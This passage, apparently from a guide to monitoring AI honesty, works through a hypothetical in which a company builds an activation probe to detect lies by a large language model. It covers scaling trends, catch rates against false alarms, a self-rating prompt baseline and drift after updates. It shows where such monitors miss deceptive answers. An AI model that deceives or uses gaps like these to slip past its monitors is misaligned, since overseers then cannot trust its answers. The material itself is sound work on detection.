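7. After every model update, refit the probe, reset the threshold and repeat the comparison with the prompt on new questions.

Suppose a company wants an honesty probe for a dense model with 128 billion parameters. It first tests smaller models from the same family, A, and from an unrelated family, B.

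| Model | Probe error (1 − AUROC) |
|---|---|
| A, 2B | 0.20 |
| A, 8B | 0.15 |
| A, 32B | 0.11 |
| B, 3B | 0.24 |
| B, 12B | 0.22 |
| B, 48B | 0.23 |
| A, MoE with 120B total and 6B active | 0.12 |

In family A, each fourfold increase in size multiplies the error by about 0.74, a trend that predicts an error of 0.08 at 128 billion parameters. Because the trend rests on only three models, the company records a range of 0.05 to 0.12 and agrees to abandon the probe if the error exceeds 0.12. The MoE model's error lies between the trend's predictions for its total size (0.08) and its active size (0.16). In family B, the error does not fall with size, so the company does not assume that the trend applies to other families.

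The final test has 300 lies and 3,000 honest answers. The probe's error on the 128B model is 0.09, within the recorded range. At the frozen threshold, the probe catches 186 lies (62%) and wrongly flags 60 honest answers (2%), twice the 1% the company intended. The prompting baseline, in which the model rates the honesty of its own answer, also flags 60 honest answers but catches only 162 lies (54%).

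Of the lies that only one method catches, the probe catches 45 and the prompt catches 21. The probe therefore catches 8 percentage points more of all the lies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13. Using both would catch 207 lies (69%) but could double the false alarms.

The probe's usefulness also depends on how common lies are. If one answer in 200 is dishonest, then 10,000 answers contain 50 lies. The probe would catch about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 199 honest answers, so about 87% of its flags would be false alarms. The company could use the flags to choose answers for review, but not as proof that the model had lied.

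The company then updates the model. On new questions, the old probe's error is 0.14, and refitting lowers it to 0.08. At the same false-alarm rate, the refitted probe catches 64% of lies, but the prompt now catches 67%. Similarly, after an update to Gemini 1.5 Flash, steering no longer outperformed examples in the prompt. The company makes the prompt its main check and keeps the probe only if the additional lies it catches are worth the extra false alarms.
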